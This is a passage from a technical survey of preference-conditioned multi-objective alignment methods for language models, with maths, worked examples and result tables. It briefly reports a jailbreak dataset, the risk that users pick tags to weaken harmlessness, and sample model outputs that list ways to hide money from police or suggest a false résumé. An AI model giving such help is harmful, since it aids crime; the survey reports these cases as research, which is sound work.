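here written for a weighted reward. If flattering answers tend to score well on helpfulness, a higher weight on helpfulness can produce more flattery, and users have no weight with which to counter it.

Correlation also limits how much a user can change the scores by moving weight from one objective to another. Suppose both rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the weights add up to 1. Moving 0.1 of weight from the second objective to the first raises the first score by about $0.1(1-\rho)/\beta$ and lowers the second by the same amount. This change is about four times as large at $\rho = -0.65$ as at $\rho = 0.6$. The value 0.6 is the correlation between two of the reward models for which RiC produced no clear front. Even a perfectly trained model would have a fairly short front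 for such a pair.

### What "50/50" means

Multiplying a reward by 3 has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 3. Equal weights therefore mean that one point on the first reward counts as much as one point on the second, and the size of a point often depends on arbitrary details of how the reward model was trained. Lee and colleagues train on the raw scores, so "50% humor, 50% helpful" counts one point of humor as much as one point of helpfulness. Their helpfulness score comes from a model trained on human comparisons, and their humor score comes from a classifier that separates humorous text from other text.

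If helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1 and humor scores have a standard deviation of 3, equal weights of 0.5 have the same effect as weights of 0.5 and 1.5 on standardised scores, which puts three quarters of the total weight on humor. Training on pairs of responses has a similar problem. Lee and colleagues note that when the weighted reward determines which response in a pair is labelled better, the reward that varies most will determine most of the labels.

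Unequal scales can even make a weight work backwards. Suppose the two rewards in this example have a correlation of 0.5, so their covariance is 1.5. Raising the weight on helpfulness by a small amount $\delta$ also lowers the weight on humor by $\delta$, so average helpfulness changes by

$$\frac{\delta\,(1 - 1.5)}{\beta},$$

which is negative. The user asks for more helpfulness and gets less, because the pressure towards humor was raising helpfulness more than the direct pressure was.

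Standardising the scores, as in RiC, reduces these problems. Putting them on a common range of 0–100, as in DPA, helps less, because two rewards with the same range can still have very different spreads. Replacing scores with ranks removes the effect of scale, but also removes information about how far apart the scores are. Lee and colleagues use smoothed ranks to choose which preferences to train on, but not to train the model itself.

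The standard deviation of a reward over a whole dataset combines differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt, but only the differences between responses affect the optimum. If harmlessness scores vary mainly because some questions are dangerous and others are not, dividing by this standard deviation leaves little variation among the possible answers to any one question, so harmlessness counts for less than its weight suggests. Also, users who call two qualities equally important are probably not comparing them in standard deviations.

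### Which trade-offs can weights reach?

In the mortgage example, no weights could select E, but a random mix of A and B had a better average. Such mixing can reach every point on the straight line between two achievable averages, so the set of achievable averages is convex. Every point on the front of a convex set has the highest weighted sum, possibly tied, for some vector of non-negative weights.

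Lee and colleagues qualify this result in two ways. A model with a fixed set of parameters may not be able to represent every random mixture. A weight of exactly zero can also leave the model at a dominated point, because the model can miss an improvement on that objective even when it would not make any other objective worse.

Even when weights can reach the whole front, evenly spaced weights may give unevenly spaced optima. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) traces this to the slope of the front. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the optimum lies where gaining one point on the first objective means losing 1.5 points on the second. If the slope barely changes along the front, a small change in the weights moves the optimum a long way.

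The table shows the best pair of scores, without a KL penalty, for three fronts that all run from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The slightly curved front satisfies $x^{1.2} + y^{1.2} = 1$.

| Weight on first objective | Straight front | Slightly curved front | Quarter circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | any point | (0.56, 0.56) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 0.6 | (1, 0) | (0.93, 0.12) | (0.83, 0.55) |
| 0.7 | (1, 0) | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.92, 0.39) |
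| 0.8 | (1, 0) | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.97, 0.24) |
| 1.0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

On the slightly curved front, nearly all the change happens between 0.5 and 0.6. A user who wants the first score to be three times the second needs a weight of about 0.555. On the straight front, no weight reliably produces that ratio, because the optimum jumps from one end to the other at 0.5, where every point is equally good.

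A KL penalty smooths the jump between responses as the weights change, but a stronger penalty also limits how far the weights can shift the probabilities. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, which score (10, 0) and (0, 10) on two objectives, and the starting model gives each half the time. At $\beta = 1$, the probability of the first response is 50% when the weight on the first objective is 0.5, 88% at 0.6 and 98% at 0.7. At $\beta = 5$, the probability is only 60% at a weight of 0.6, and it reaches just 88% when all the weight is on the first objective.

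These are still averages, and a smooth curve of averages can hide abrupt differences between the responses people see. At $\beta = 1$ and a weight of 0.6, the average score is (8.8, 1.2), but no response has scores close to that. Most users get the first response, and about one in eight gets the opposite extreme.

### Matching scores to weights

He and colleagues want the weights to describe the result directly. In their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), a preference vector of (0.6, 0.4) is a request for scores in roughly that proportion. The model still maximises its rewards, but under the constraint

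$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(\mathbb{E}[r_i(x,y)] - w_i\big)^2 \le \phi$$

for every preference vector used in training. In practice, the training algorithm, a version of PPO, replaces this hard limit with a penalty for exceeding it.

They illustrate the idea with a simulated fisherman who has 200 time steps and can spend each one fishing or gathering wood. Either activity succeeds half the time and earns one fish or one piece of wood. However he divides his time, he collects about 100 items, so the front is the straight line

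$$\text{fish} + \text{wood} = 100.$$

He and colleagues first used PPO to train nine separate policies, each with a different weight on wood, from 0.1 to 0.9. The results did not follow the weights consistently, and one objective tended to dominate. A single MOC policy, which takes the weight on wood as an input, reached the Pareto front at points close to the requested proportions.

They present this as a weakness of weighted sums, but the extreme results are correct if the goal is to maximize the weighted sum. With a weight of 0.6 on wood and 0.4 on fish, gathering only wood earns a weighted reward of 60, an even split earns 50, and fishing all day earns 40. Someone who wants 60 pieces of wood and 40 fish must value each further piece of wood less as the pile grows, and fixed weights cannot express this non-linear preference. MOC gives this person what they want, but it would be the wrong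 method for someone who values wood at one and a half times as much as fish, however much of each they have.

Matching also requires the scores to have a common unit. Suppose we measure the reward for wood in kilograms instead of pieces, and each piece weighs 5 kg. An even split now means as many kilograms of wood as fish, or about 17 pieces of wood and 83 fish instead of 50 of each. Under a weighted sum, the same change of unit would instead lead the fisherman to gather only wood.

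The scores need a meaningful zero as well. Fish and wood have one, since collecting nothing scores zero, but the zero point of a reward model trained on comparisons is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every helpfulness score leaves the optimum of a weighted sum unchanged but makes the matching constraint impossible to meet.

For language models, He and colleagues therefore normalise each reward with a running mean and standard deviation:

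$$\frac{r - r_{\text{mean}}}{2\,r_{\text{std}}} + 1.$$

They say that this puts the rewards in a range consistent with the preference vector, but the two ranges only partly overlap. An average response scores 1, and most responses score between 0 and 2, while the weights lie between 0 and 1. Taken literally as target scores, a weight of 1 is an average score, and a weight of 0.5 is one standard deviation below average. Even with He and colleagues' tolerance of $\phi = 0.1$, equal scores meet the constraint for an even split only if both are at least 0.37 standard deviations below average. The reward term pushes scores up, so it works against the penalty once the scores pass this level.

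He et al. describe their constraint as an approximation that takes less computation than comparing the directions of the two vectors. The approximation can be poor. For example, normalised scores of (1, 1) have the same direction as (0.5, 0.5), but their mean squared difference is 0.25, well over the constraint's limit.

The constraint also applies to averages over all prompts, so a model could satisfy a request for equal helpfulness and harmlessness by fully answering half of the dangerous questions and refusing the rest.

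## Training the conditioned model with preference pairs and reinforcement learning

RiC and DPA both train by imitation. DPA discards all but the best of its sampled responses, so the model gets no direct signal about what made the others worse. Other methods use the weaker responses too. They train the model with either DPO, which learns from pairs of responses, or reinforcement learning, which learns from scores. Both raise the probability of responses that suit the stated preference and lower the probability of those that don't.

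### From a comparison to a loss

DPO starts from the formula for the ideal solution of RLHF with a KL penalty. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. The remaining gap can go straight into the loss that normally trains a reward model. For a conditioned model, the preference vector $\mathbf{w}$ is part of the prompt, and the loss for a better response $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$ is

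$$-\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x,\mathbf{w})}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x,\mathbf{w})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x,\mathbf{w})}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x,\mathbf{w})}.$$

Each update increases the margin $m$, with a strength proportional to $1-\sigma(m)$. This factor is 0.5 at the start, when the model equals $\pi_0$, and falls to 0.05 when the margin reaches 3. Pairs that the model already separates well therefore have little effect.

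The loss does not specify which of the two responses is better. For a conditioned model, that has to depend on the stated preference, and the methods differ mainly in how they choose the better response.

### Requested levels in Controllable Preference Optimization

*Controllable Preference Optimization* (CPO; Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) puts target scores in the prompt, as SteerLM and RiC do. The user requests a level with a tag such as "Helpfulness: 5", where 5 is the maximum. The user can also leave some objectives untagged, and the model should then do as well as it can on those.

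Training has two stages. Supervised fine-tuning on 114,000 examples, about half of them ordinary conversations, first teaches the model what the tags mean. The second stage applies DPO to 120,000 pairs. To decide which response in a pair is better, Guo and colleagues compute

$$R = \sum_i \omega_i g_i, \qquad g_i = \begin{cases} -\lambda_i\,|p_i - c_i| & \text{if a tag requests level } c_i,\\ p_i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

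where $p_i$ is the response's rating on objective $i$. The developer chooses $\omega_i$, the importance of each objective, and $\lambda_i$, the cost of missing a requested level.

Suppose a user requests a helpfulness of 3 and leaves honesty untagged, with both $\omega_i$ equal to 0.5. Response A is rated 5 for helpfulness and 5 for honesty, and response B is rated 3 and 4. B matches the requested helpfulness exactly and A misses it by two points, but A scores one point higher on honesty. A therefore wins whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.5, including at the value of 0.4 that Guo and colleagues recommend. They found that increasing $\lambda$ gave tighter control but eventually worse answers.

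They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and a new dataset of 3,000 harmful instructions, each with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). GPT-4 then scored the responses from 1 to 10 on three benchmarks, one for each objective. In the table, Curry-DPO is a version of DPO that trains on the objectives one after another.

| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
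|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.53 | 8.20 | 2.58 | 5.77 |
| PPO | 6.65 | 8.14 | 2.96 | 5.92 |
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| CPO, helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| CPO, honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| CPO, harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |

The tags clearly work. Harmlessness more than doubles between the helpfulness tag and the harmlessness tag, at a cost of three points of helpfulness.

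Guo and colleagues' main result is an average of 7.69, well above every baseline, but it combines the helpfulness score from the first CPO row, the honesty score from the second and the harmlessness score from the third. To achieve this average, someone would have to know which kind of question was coming and set the tag to match. With one tag for all three benchmarks, CPO does no better than Curry-DPO. In addition, the harmlessness benchmark consists of jailbreak attempts, and a person attempting a jailbreak has no reason to request harmlessness, a risk of misuse that Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

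Tags can also be combined. When the model was asked how to hide money from the police, with helpfulness and honesty both set to 5, it listed offshore accounts, trusts and shell companies. When a third tag for harmlessness was added, it said that hiding money from the police was illegal and suggested retirement accounts and tax planning instead.

### Fresh pairs under a sampled preference

CPO needs a rating on every objective for every response in its data. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, point out that such data are scarce, because preferences about different objectives usually come from separate datasets. CPO's pairs also stay fixed throughout training, while the model's own responses change. Gupta and colleagues' method, Multi-Objective Online DPO (MO-ODPO), avoids both problems by generating new pairs during training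 and scoring them with separate reward models. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random preference vector, with entries rounded to one decimal place that add up to 1.
2. Put the weights in front of the prompt as a short system instruction, such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
3. Sample two responses from the current model.
4. Score both responses with each reward model, which sees the original prompt without the weights, and compute the weighted rewards.
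5. Label the response with the higher weighted reward as preferred and update the model with the DPO loss.

Suppose response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and response B scores 0.5 and 0.8. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, A wins by 0.78 to 0.56. With the weights swapped, B wins by 0.74 to 0.42. The preferred response changes at a helpfulness weight of about 0.56. The model learns to use the weights in the prompt because they determine which of the same two responses it is trained to prefer. If A were better on both rewards, it would win at every weight, and the pair would teach the model to write better responses but not how to use the weights.

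Gupta and colleagues tested the method on PaLM 2 XS, a Google model from 2023, and on the smaller PaLM 2 XXS. They traded helpfulness against harmlessness on HH-RLHF. On Reddit TL;DR, they traded summary quality against entailment, which measures whether the post supports the summary. All methods had roughly the same compute:

- Rewarded Soups, with reinforcement learning for each of its two models.
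- ODPO Soups, the same method with online DPO for each model.
- Prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning, which uses the same weights in the prompt as MO-ODPO but trains with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO.
- RiC.

MO-ODPO's front dominated those of Rewarded Soups, prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning and RiC on both datasets and at both model sizes, and its points were spaced fairly evenly. It did not dominate the front of ODPO Soups, which extended further at the ends because its two specialists reached the highest score on each single reward. Between the ends, ODPO Soups offered worse trade-offs because each specialist did poorly on the reward it had not trained on.

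The comparison with prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning is the most informative about the choice of algorithm, because both methods have the same interface. The lead over Rewarded Soups could come from online DPO, conditioning, or both.

These fronts are measured with the same reward models that guided training, so Gupta and colleagues also used an outside judge, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, to compare 1,000 responses from MO-ODPO with those of each baseline at weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the two responses was swapped, and a method won only if it was better on one quality and at least tied on the other. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3–15% higher than the baselines'. Its lead was smallest over prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning, and the differences were larger on HH-RLHF than on summaries.

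In one example from the paper, a user asks about getting a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, MO-ODPO advised against it and listed the risks, while the model trained with REINFORCE suggested making up skills for a false résumé. With a weight of 0.2, both models declined. MO-ODPO gave better answers, but they also changed less between the two weights.

The training curves on TL;DR are the most direct evidence against pure imitation. RiC had a well-spread front early on, but further training did not move it outwards. After one epoch (a full pass through the prompts), MO-ODPO had a narrow front with higher rewards than RiC, and the next two epochs widened it considerably. The pattern was similar on HH-RLHF.

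Both curves make sense given what each method learns from. RiC's training data contain a wide range of scores with matching labels, so the model can quickly spread its responses across that range, but it only imitates those data. At the start of training, an MO-ODPO model has not learned to use the weights. Pairs in which one response is better on both rewards train it in the same direction whatever the weights, so it probably learns first what all the preferences have in common and only later where they differ.

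### A front that stayed collapsed

Lee and colleagues tried and failed to reproduce MO-ODPO in 2026. No available implementation would run in their set-up, so they wrote their own for Llama-2 7B and trained it with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small matrices added to the model and trained while its original parameters stay fixed. They tried three learning rates, three distributions of training preferences and two values of $\beta$. On BeaverTails, the average scores barely changed with the stated weights, both for harmlessness versus helpfulness and for humor versus helpfulness. Training for up to four epochs raised the scores slightly but did not widen their range.

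Their explanation is that the loss uses only the order of the two responses. A lead of 0.01 in weighted reward produces the same label as a lead of 0.5. The labels can therefore teach the model to follow the weights only if its responses already vary along both objectives. If two responses differ in helpfulness but hardly in harmlessness, the more helpful one is preferred at almost every weight. Unequal reward scales are a less likely cause, because Lee and colleagues had rescaled both rewards to about 0–1, as Gupta and colleagues did.

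This may be right, but it is hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' finding that the harmlessness and helpfulness models put only 26% of response pairs in the same order. When the two models disagree about two responses to the same prompt, the weights determine which response is preferred, so the labels should have contained plenty of information about the preference. But if the 26% figure includes pairs of responses to different prompts, it is weaker evidence about the pairs used in training.

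Lee and colleagues note that the original experiments used a larger model, longer training and full fine-tuning, and describe the collapse as a property of their own setting. MO-ODPO may well work as reported on PaLM 2, but a developer may not get the same result with adapters on an open 7B model.

### Responses that reveal the preference

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (MI-EPO), address a milder version of the same problem. In their tests, MO-ODPO's output changed with the weights, but the scores of responses written under different weights overlapped heavily. To fix this, they reward responses that make it possible to infer which preference produced them.

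Mutual information measures how much a response $Y$ to a prompt $X$ reduces uncertainty about the preference vector $W$ behind it:

$$I(Y; W \mid X) = H(W \mid X) - H(W \mid X, Y),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a model ignores the preference vector, its responses reveal nothing about it and the mutual information is zero.

Computing this quantity exactly is impractical, so Xie and colleagues use a loss that resembles DPO. Ordinary DPO holds the preference fixed and compares two responses. The new term holds the response fixed and compares two preferences, the vector $\mathbf{w}^+$ that produced the response and another random vector $\mathbf{w}^-$:

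$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta_w\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,\mathbf{w}^+)}{\pi_0(y\mid x,\mathbf{w}^+)} - \beta_w\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,\mathbf{w}^-)}{\pi_0(y\mid x,\mathbf{w}^-)}\right).$$

Training treats the first part as a constant, so the term only makes the response less likely under the wrong preference. Otherwise, the model could also reduce the loss by raising the probability of whatever it had just written.

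The term does not measure whether a response suits its preference. A model could satisfy it by starting responses with "Sure" whenever the helpfulness weight exceeded one half, so the rest of the loss has to make the differences between responses reflect the preferences. The term also treats $\mathbf{w}^-$ as wrong however close it is to $\mathbf{w}^+$, although users with nearly identical preferences should get nearly identical responses.

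Xie and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on 8,000 examples from a safety dataset related to BeaverTails, and Qwen3-8B on 8,000 dialogues from HH-RLHF. Each cell in the table gives the MO-ODPO result followed by the MI-EPO result. The weighted reward is an average over the stated preferences. Dispersion measures how much scores vary between responses to the same stated preference. Lower values mean more consistent behaviour, although part of the variation reflects differences between the test questions.

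| Task | Hypervolume | Weighted reward | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, two objectives | 1.54 → 2.70 | 0.82 → 1.01 | 0.62 → 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B, two objectives | 1.68 → 1.98 | 0.64 → 0.68 | 0.57 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B, three objectives | 3.12 → 5.84 | 0.27 → 0.35 | 0.47 → 0.44 |

Hypervolume rose by 75% on the safety task (the paper's text gives 68.8%) and by 87% with three objectives, but by only 18% with two objectives on Qwen3-8B, where dispersion hardly changed. Both methods had larger hypervolumes than RiC and Rewarded Soups on all three tasks.

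MO-ODPO did not collapse in Xie and colleagues' experiments, even though they used adapters of the same size as Lee and colleagues, models of similar size and fewer training prompts, so none of those factors alone can explain the failed reproduction. However, the two groups appear to have trained with different losses. Lee and colleagues followed Gupta and colleagues in assigning each pair one label from the weighted reward, while Xie and colleagues describe MO-ODPO as a weighted sum of DPO losses, with a separate label for each objective.

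The two versions behave differently when the objectives disagree. Suppose A is more helpful and B more harmless, and let $m$ be the model's margin in favour of A. The weighted sum is

$$-w_1\log\sigma(m) - w_2\log\sigma(-m),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(m) = w_1$. With a helpfulness weight of 0.7, the loss favours A with a probability of 70%, and with equal weights it favours neither. Every such pair gives a graded signal that changes with the weights, while a single label simply flips at one point. This may be why the front opened up for one group and not the other.

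However, the graded signal ignores how much the responses differ on each reward. If A scores (0.9, 0.50) and B scores (0.3, 0.51), each wins on one reward, so the graded signal is a tie at equal weights, whereas the single label correctly ranks A higher.

### PPO with a value estimate for each reward

Reinforcement learning can use the size of every score directly. In Multi-Objective Control (MOC), He and colleagues train with PPO on a prompt that contains the preference vector, and they add the penalty for scores that don't match the weights.

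PPO needs an advantage for each token, measured against an expected score. That expectation comes from a value head, a small network on top of the language model that predicts the final score from the text so far. MOC has one value head per reward, so the advantages $A_1, A_2, \dots$ stay separate until the update combines them. When the normalised scores $r_j$ are too far from the weights, the update multiplies the advantage for reward $j$ by

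$$c_1 w_j - c_2\,(r_j - w_j), \qquad c_1 + c_2 = 1.$$

The first part raises the weighted reward and the second reduces the mismatch. For a response with average scores, which normalisation sets to 1, weights of (0.8, 0.2) and equal coefficients give multipliers of 0.3 and −0.3. Training therefore pushes against the second reward, even though its weight is positive. With equal weights, both multipliers are zero. This suggests that the penalty probably works largely by separating the results for different preferences.

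He and colleagues adjust the coefficients during training to make the combined gradient as short as possible. By a known result, this gives a direction that improves both terms whenever one exists. Suppose the reward term improves in the direction (2, 0) and the matching term in the direction (−1, 1). Equal coefficients of 0.5 give (0.5, 0.5), which improves the reward but leaves the match unchanged. The shortest combination has coefficients of 0.4 and 0.6 and gives (0.2, 0.6), which improves both at the same rate.

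Computing separate gradients for a 7-billion-parameter model would take a lot of compute, so MOC applies the rule to the advantages instead. This requires no extra backward passes, and with only two terms the coefficients have an exact formula. However, the guarantee of joint improvement does not automatically hold when the rule is applied to advantages. He et al. put the total compute close to that of RLHF with a single reward. With 8-bit parameters and LoRA, training fits on one 48 GB A6000 GPU.

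The main experiments use Llama-2 7B and prompts from HH-RLHF. Kendall's tau measures how closely the results follow the order of the weights, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relation.

| Method | Hypervolume, humor–helpful | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | Tau, humor–helpful | Tau, harmless–helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 14.18 | 10.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RiC | 6.69 | 9.26 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
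| Multi-objective RLHF | 6.77 | 9.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rewarded Soups | 6.10 | 8.91 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Multi-objective RLHF ties with MOC on tau for both reward pairs, although He and colleagues write that MOC significantly outperforms all the baselines on this measure. MOC's advantage is in hypervolume, especially for humor against helpfulness. The size of that lead is surprising because multi-objective RLHF trains a separate model directly on each weighted reward. Some of the lead may come from the number of points, since multi-objective RLHF had five preference vectors and the other methods had eleven.

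These baselines do not include another single model trained online with weights in its prompt, so the closest comparison is an ablation on Qwen2.5-7B. With both the reward term and the matching penalty, hypervolume was 10.91 and tau 0.96. Without the matching penalty they fell to 6.33 and 0.56, and without the reward term to 1.87 and 0.02. Plain PPO with weights in the prompt therefore did poorly in this set-up, but the penalty is evidently not the only way to get a model to follow its weights. Gupta and colleagues found that an approach similar to plain PPO was MO-ODPO's closest rival in the judge's comparisons, and Lee and colleagues got wide fronts from PPO without a matching penalty by adapting which preferences they trained on.

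MOC trains on eleven preference vectors in steps of 0.1, so He and colleagues also tested it on four random sets of other weights. Tau was 1.00 for every set and both pairs of objectives, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 for RiC. For harmlessness against helpfulness, MOC's hypervolume ranged from 13.3 to 15.6, and RiC's from 9.3 to 10.4. This is a fairly easy test of generalisation, because every weight is within 0.05 of one used in training.

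Control was weaker with three objectives. Over eleven preference vectors, MOC's tau averaged 0.66, compared with 0.33 for RiC, but was only 0.51 for helpfulness. MOC also had a higher hypervolume than RiC, at 50.3 compared with 27.6.

The same reward models supplied the training signal and the evaluation scores, and the printed responses are less impressive than those scores. In one example, a user asks how to get close to a crocodile without being bitten. With all the weight on humor, the model recommends a really big hat. With equal weights, it suggests enchantments and leather armour, as if the question were about a video game. With all the weight on helpfulness, it advises approaching slowly and perhaps throwing some food.

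## Choosing which trade-offs to train on

A conditioned model learns from the preference vectors used in training, so the developer has to decide how often each one appears. DPA draws its angle evenly between −45° and 0°, MOC uses eleven fixed vectors, and MO-ODPO draws at random from a distribution with an adjustable shape. The choice matters because real models get a limited number of updates and share their parameters among all the trade-offs, so the distribution can determine whether the model learns the middle of the front at all. With unlimited capacity and training, it would not matter, because a model that responds as well as possible to every vector also has the highest average over any distribution of them, as Lee and colleagues note.

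### The Dirichlet distribution

Random weights usually come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates vectors of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. It has one parameter per objective, the concentration $\alpha_i$, and its density is

$$p(\mathbf{w}) \propto \prod_{i=1}^k w_i^{\alpha_i - 1}.$$

The average weight on objective $i$ is $\alpha_i / S$, where $S$ is the sum of the concentrations. The ratios between the concentrations therefore determine the average weights, and a larger $S$ makes the draws cluster more tightly around them.

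For two objectives with the same concentration $a$, the density of the weight $w$ on one of them is proportional to $(w(1-w))^{a-1}$. At $a = 1$ the exponent is zero and every weight is equally likely. Above 1, the density peaks at equal weights. Below 1, the exponent is negative and the density is highest near 0 and 1, so draws that heavily favour one objective are more common than at $a = 1$.

| Concentrations | Weight within 0.1 of either end | Weight between 0.4 and 0.6 | Standard deviation |
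|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 41% | 13% | 0.35 |
| (1, 1) | 20% | 20% | 0.29 |
| (5, 5) | 0.2% | 47% | 0.15 |

At (5, 5), a weight within 0.05 of either end comes up about once in 15,000 draws, so training includes almost no requests for a single objective.

A uniform distribution over the weights produces fewer lopsided trade-offs as the number of objectives grows, even though it looks like a neutral choice. With every concentration parameter set to 1, which makes the distribution uniform, one objective gets more than 80% of the weight in 40% of draws for two objectives, 12% for three and 0.8% for five.

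### Two opposite collapses

Gupta and colleagues varied the concentration when they trained PaLM 2 XS with MO-ODPO. On HH-RLHF, low concentrations produced a model that was either helpful or harmless, with nothing in between, and higher ones gave better control. On Reddit TL;DR, high concentrations gave worse control, and the model's summaries stayed around a single point on the front whatever the weights. The best values were 1.0 for HH-RLHF and 0.7 for TL;DR.

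They conclude that a suitable distribution easily avoids collapse without lowering the rewards. That is true for a developer who can do several training runs, but a value tuned on one task may work badly on the next.

They don't explain the reversal, but it may come from how MO-ODPO labels its pairs. On HH-RLHF, one extreme calls for answering and the other for refusing. If most draws are near the ends, the model can earn nearly the full reward by simply switching between the two. On TL;DR, the labels may hardly ever change if most draws are near the middle. Suppose one summary leads by 0.3 on quality and trails by 0.05 on entailment. It wins unless the quality weight is below 0.14. At concentrations of (5, 5), only 0.5% of draws fall below that point, so the pair would get the same label almost every time, and the model would learn to write one kind of summary. The share of draws below that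 point is 14% for a uniform distribution and 25% at (0.5, 0.5).

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues had already warned of this sensitivity in *Conditional Language Policy* (2024). According to Lee and colleagues, the paper's prompt-conditioned baseline was particularly sensitive to the distribution and became more steerable as the distribution narrowed. This agrees with the HH-RLHF result above but not with the TL;DR result.

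Sensitivity to the concentration also seems to depend on the training method. *COS-DPO* (2024), which trains a conditioned model with DPO, describes the concentration as the key parameter to tune but the method as generally robust to it. Its tests on ranking web search results showed a trade-off between the diversity of preference vectors and overall quality under a fixed training budget.

*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment* identifies two possible causes of poor control other than sampling, on the task of helpfulness against harmlessness. Conflicting gradients fragment the model's behaviour across preferences, and weighted sums miss the parts of the Pareto front that bend inwards. In the paper's experiments, fixing only one of these problems was not enough. Better sampling might reduce the fragmentation, but it can't make weighted sums reach the parts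 of the front they miss.

### Changing the distribution during training

A preset schedule is one alternative to a fixed distribution. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) starts with equal weights and gradually widens the range. Its method, LambdaMix, trains one adapter per objective and uses the preference vector to mix them, so the preference enters through the parameters instead of the prompt.

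In their ablations on Qwen3.5-9B, preferences strongly affected the model's responses only when training varied the mixture and the reward weights together. After full training, average helpfulness varied by 1.93 and average harmlessness by 1.98 across the preferences they tested. When they fixed both the mixture and the reward weights at (0.5, 0.5) during training, the ranges shrank to 0.12 and 0.17. Varying only one of the two gave ranges of at most 0.14 and 0.17. These ablations don't compare the schedule with a constant distribution, so they don't show how much the gradual widening helps.

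A preset schedule also can't adapt to whatever proves difficult for the model. Researchers had tackled this problem outside language models, in Pareto set learning, which trains a network to produce a solution for any preference vector. According to *Evolutionary Preference Sampling for Pareto Set Learning* (2024), earlier work often sampled the vectors uniformly. *Data-Driven Preference Sampling for Pareto Front Learning* (2024) instead selects the most useful vectors from the previous epoch and uses them to update a mixture of Dirichlet distributions.

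### MAESTRO's max-min objective

Lee and colleagues use MAESTRO to adapt the distribution of preferences on which a language model is trained. They prove that the standard objective, which maximises the average weighted reward over a fixed distribution, can lower the reward on a small group of difficult preferences to raise the average. Suppose one model has a weighted reward of 2.0 on easy preferences and 1.0 on hard ones, while another has 2.3 and 0.7. If 90% of the sampled preferences are easy, the averages are 1.90 and 2.14, so training favours the second model even though it is worse on the hard preferences.

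MAESTRO maximises the average under the least favourable distribution instead:

$$\max_\theta \; \min_{\boldsymbol\alpha} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim \text{Dir}(\boldsymbol\alpha)}\big[J_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi_\theta)\big],$$

where $J_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi_\theta)$ is the average weighted reward when the prompt states $\mathbf{w}$. The concentrations stay between 0.001 and 100. Training on the single worst vector would ignore progress everywhere else and could jump abruptly from one vector to another. A Dirichlet distribution always covers a neighbourhood. Even at (100, 100), the weights have a standard deviation of 0.035.

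Each iteration has three steps:

1. Draw eight prompts, and a preference vector for each from the current distribution. The model writes a response to each prompt, and the reward models score it.
2. Update the concentrations so that preferences with low scores come up more often.
3. Draw 64 more prompts, with vectors from the new distribution, and update the model with PPO, with one value head per reward, as in MOC, and the stated weights to combine the advantages.

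The second step uses scores relative to the batch rather than the raw rewards. For $B$ responses, response $j$ gets the following score on an objective:

$$\tilde r_j = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j'\neq j}\sigma(r_j - r_{j'}).$$

Each comparison contributes nearly 1 if the response is far ahead of the other one, 0.5 if they tie, and nearly 0 if it is far behind. The result is a smoothed rank between 0 and 1. The preference vector then combines the ranks into a single number, $R_j = \mathbf{w}_j^\top \tilde{\mathbf{r}}_j$, and the concentrations change by

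$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta \hat g_i}, \qquad \hat g_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_j (R_j - \bar R)\big(\log w_{j,i} - \psi(\alpha_i) + \psi(S)\big).$$

Here $\bar R$ is the batch average, $\eta$ is a step size (0.1 for two objectives), and $\psi$ is the digamma function. The average of $\log w_i$ under the distribution is $\psi(\alpha_i) - \psi(S)$, so the last bracket measures whether a response had more or less weight than usual on objective $i$. If responses with more weight on objective $i$ score poorly, $\hat g_i$ is negative and $\alpha_i$ rises.

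### One update with numbers

The table shows an invented batch of four responses, half the size of the real one. Harmlessness comes first in each pair.

| Weights | Raw rewards | Smoothed ranks | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (2, −2) | (0.91, 0.09) | 0.83 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 |
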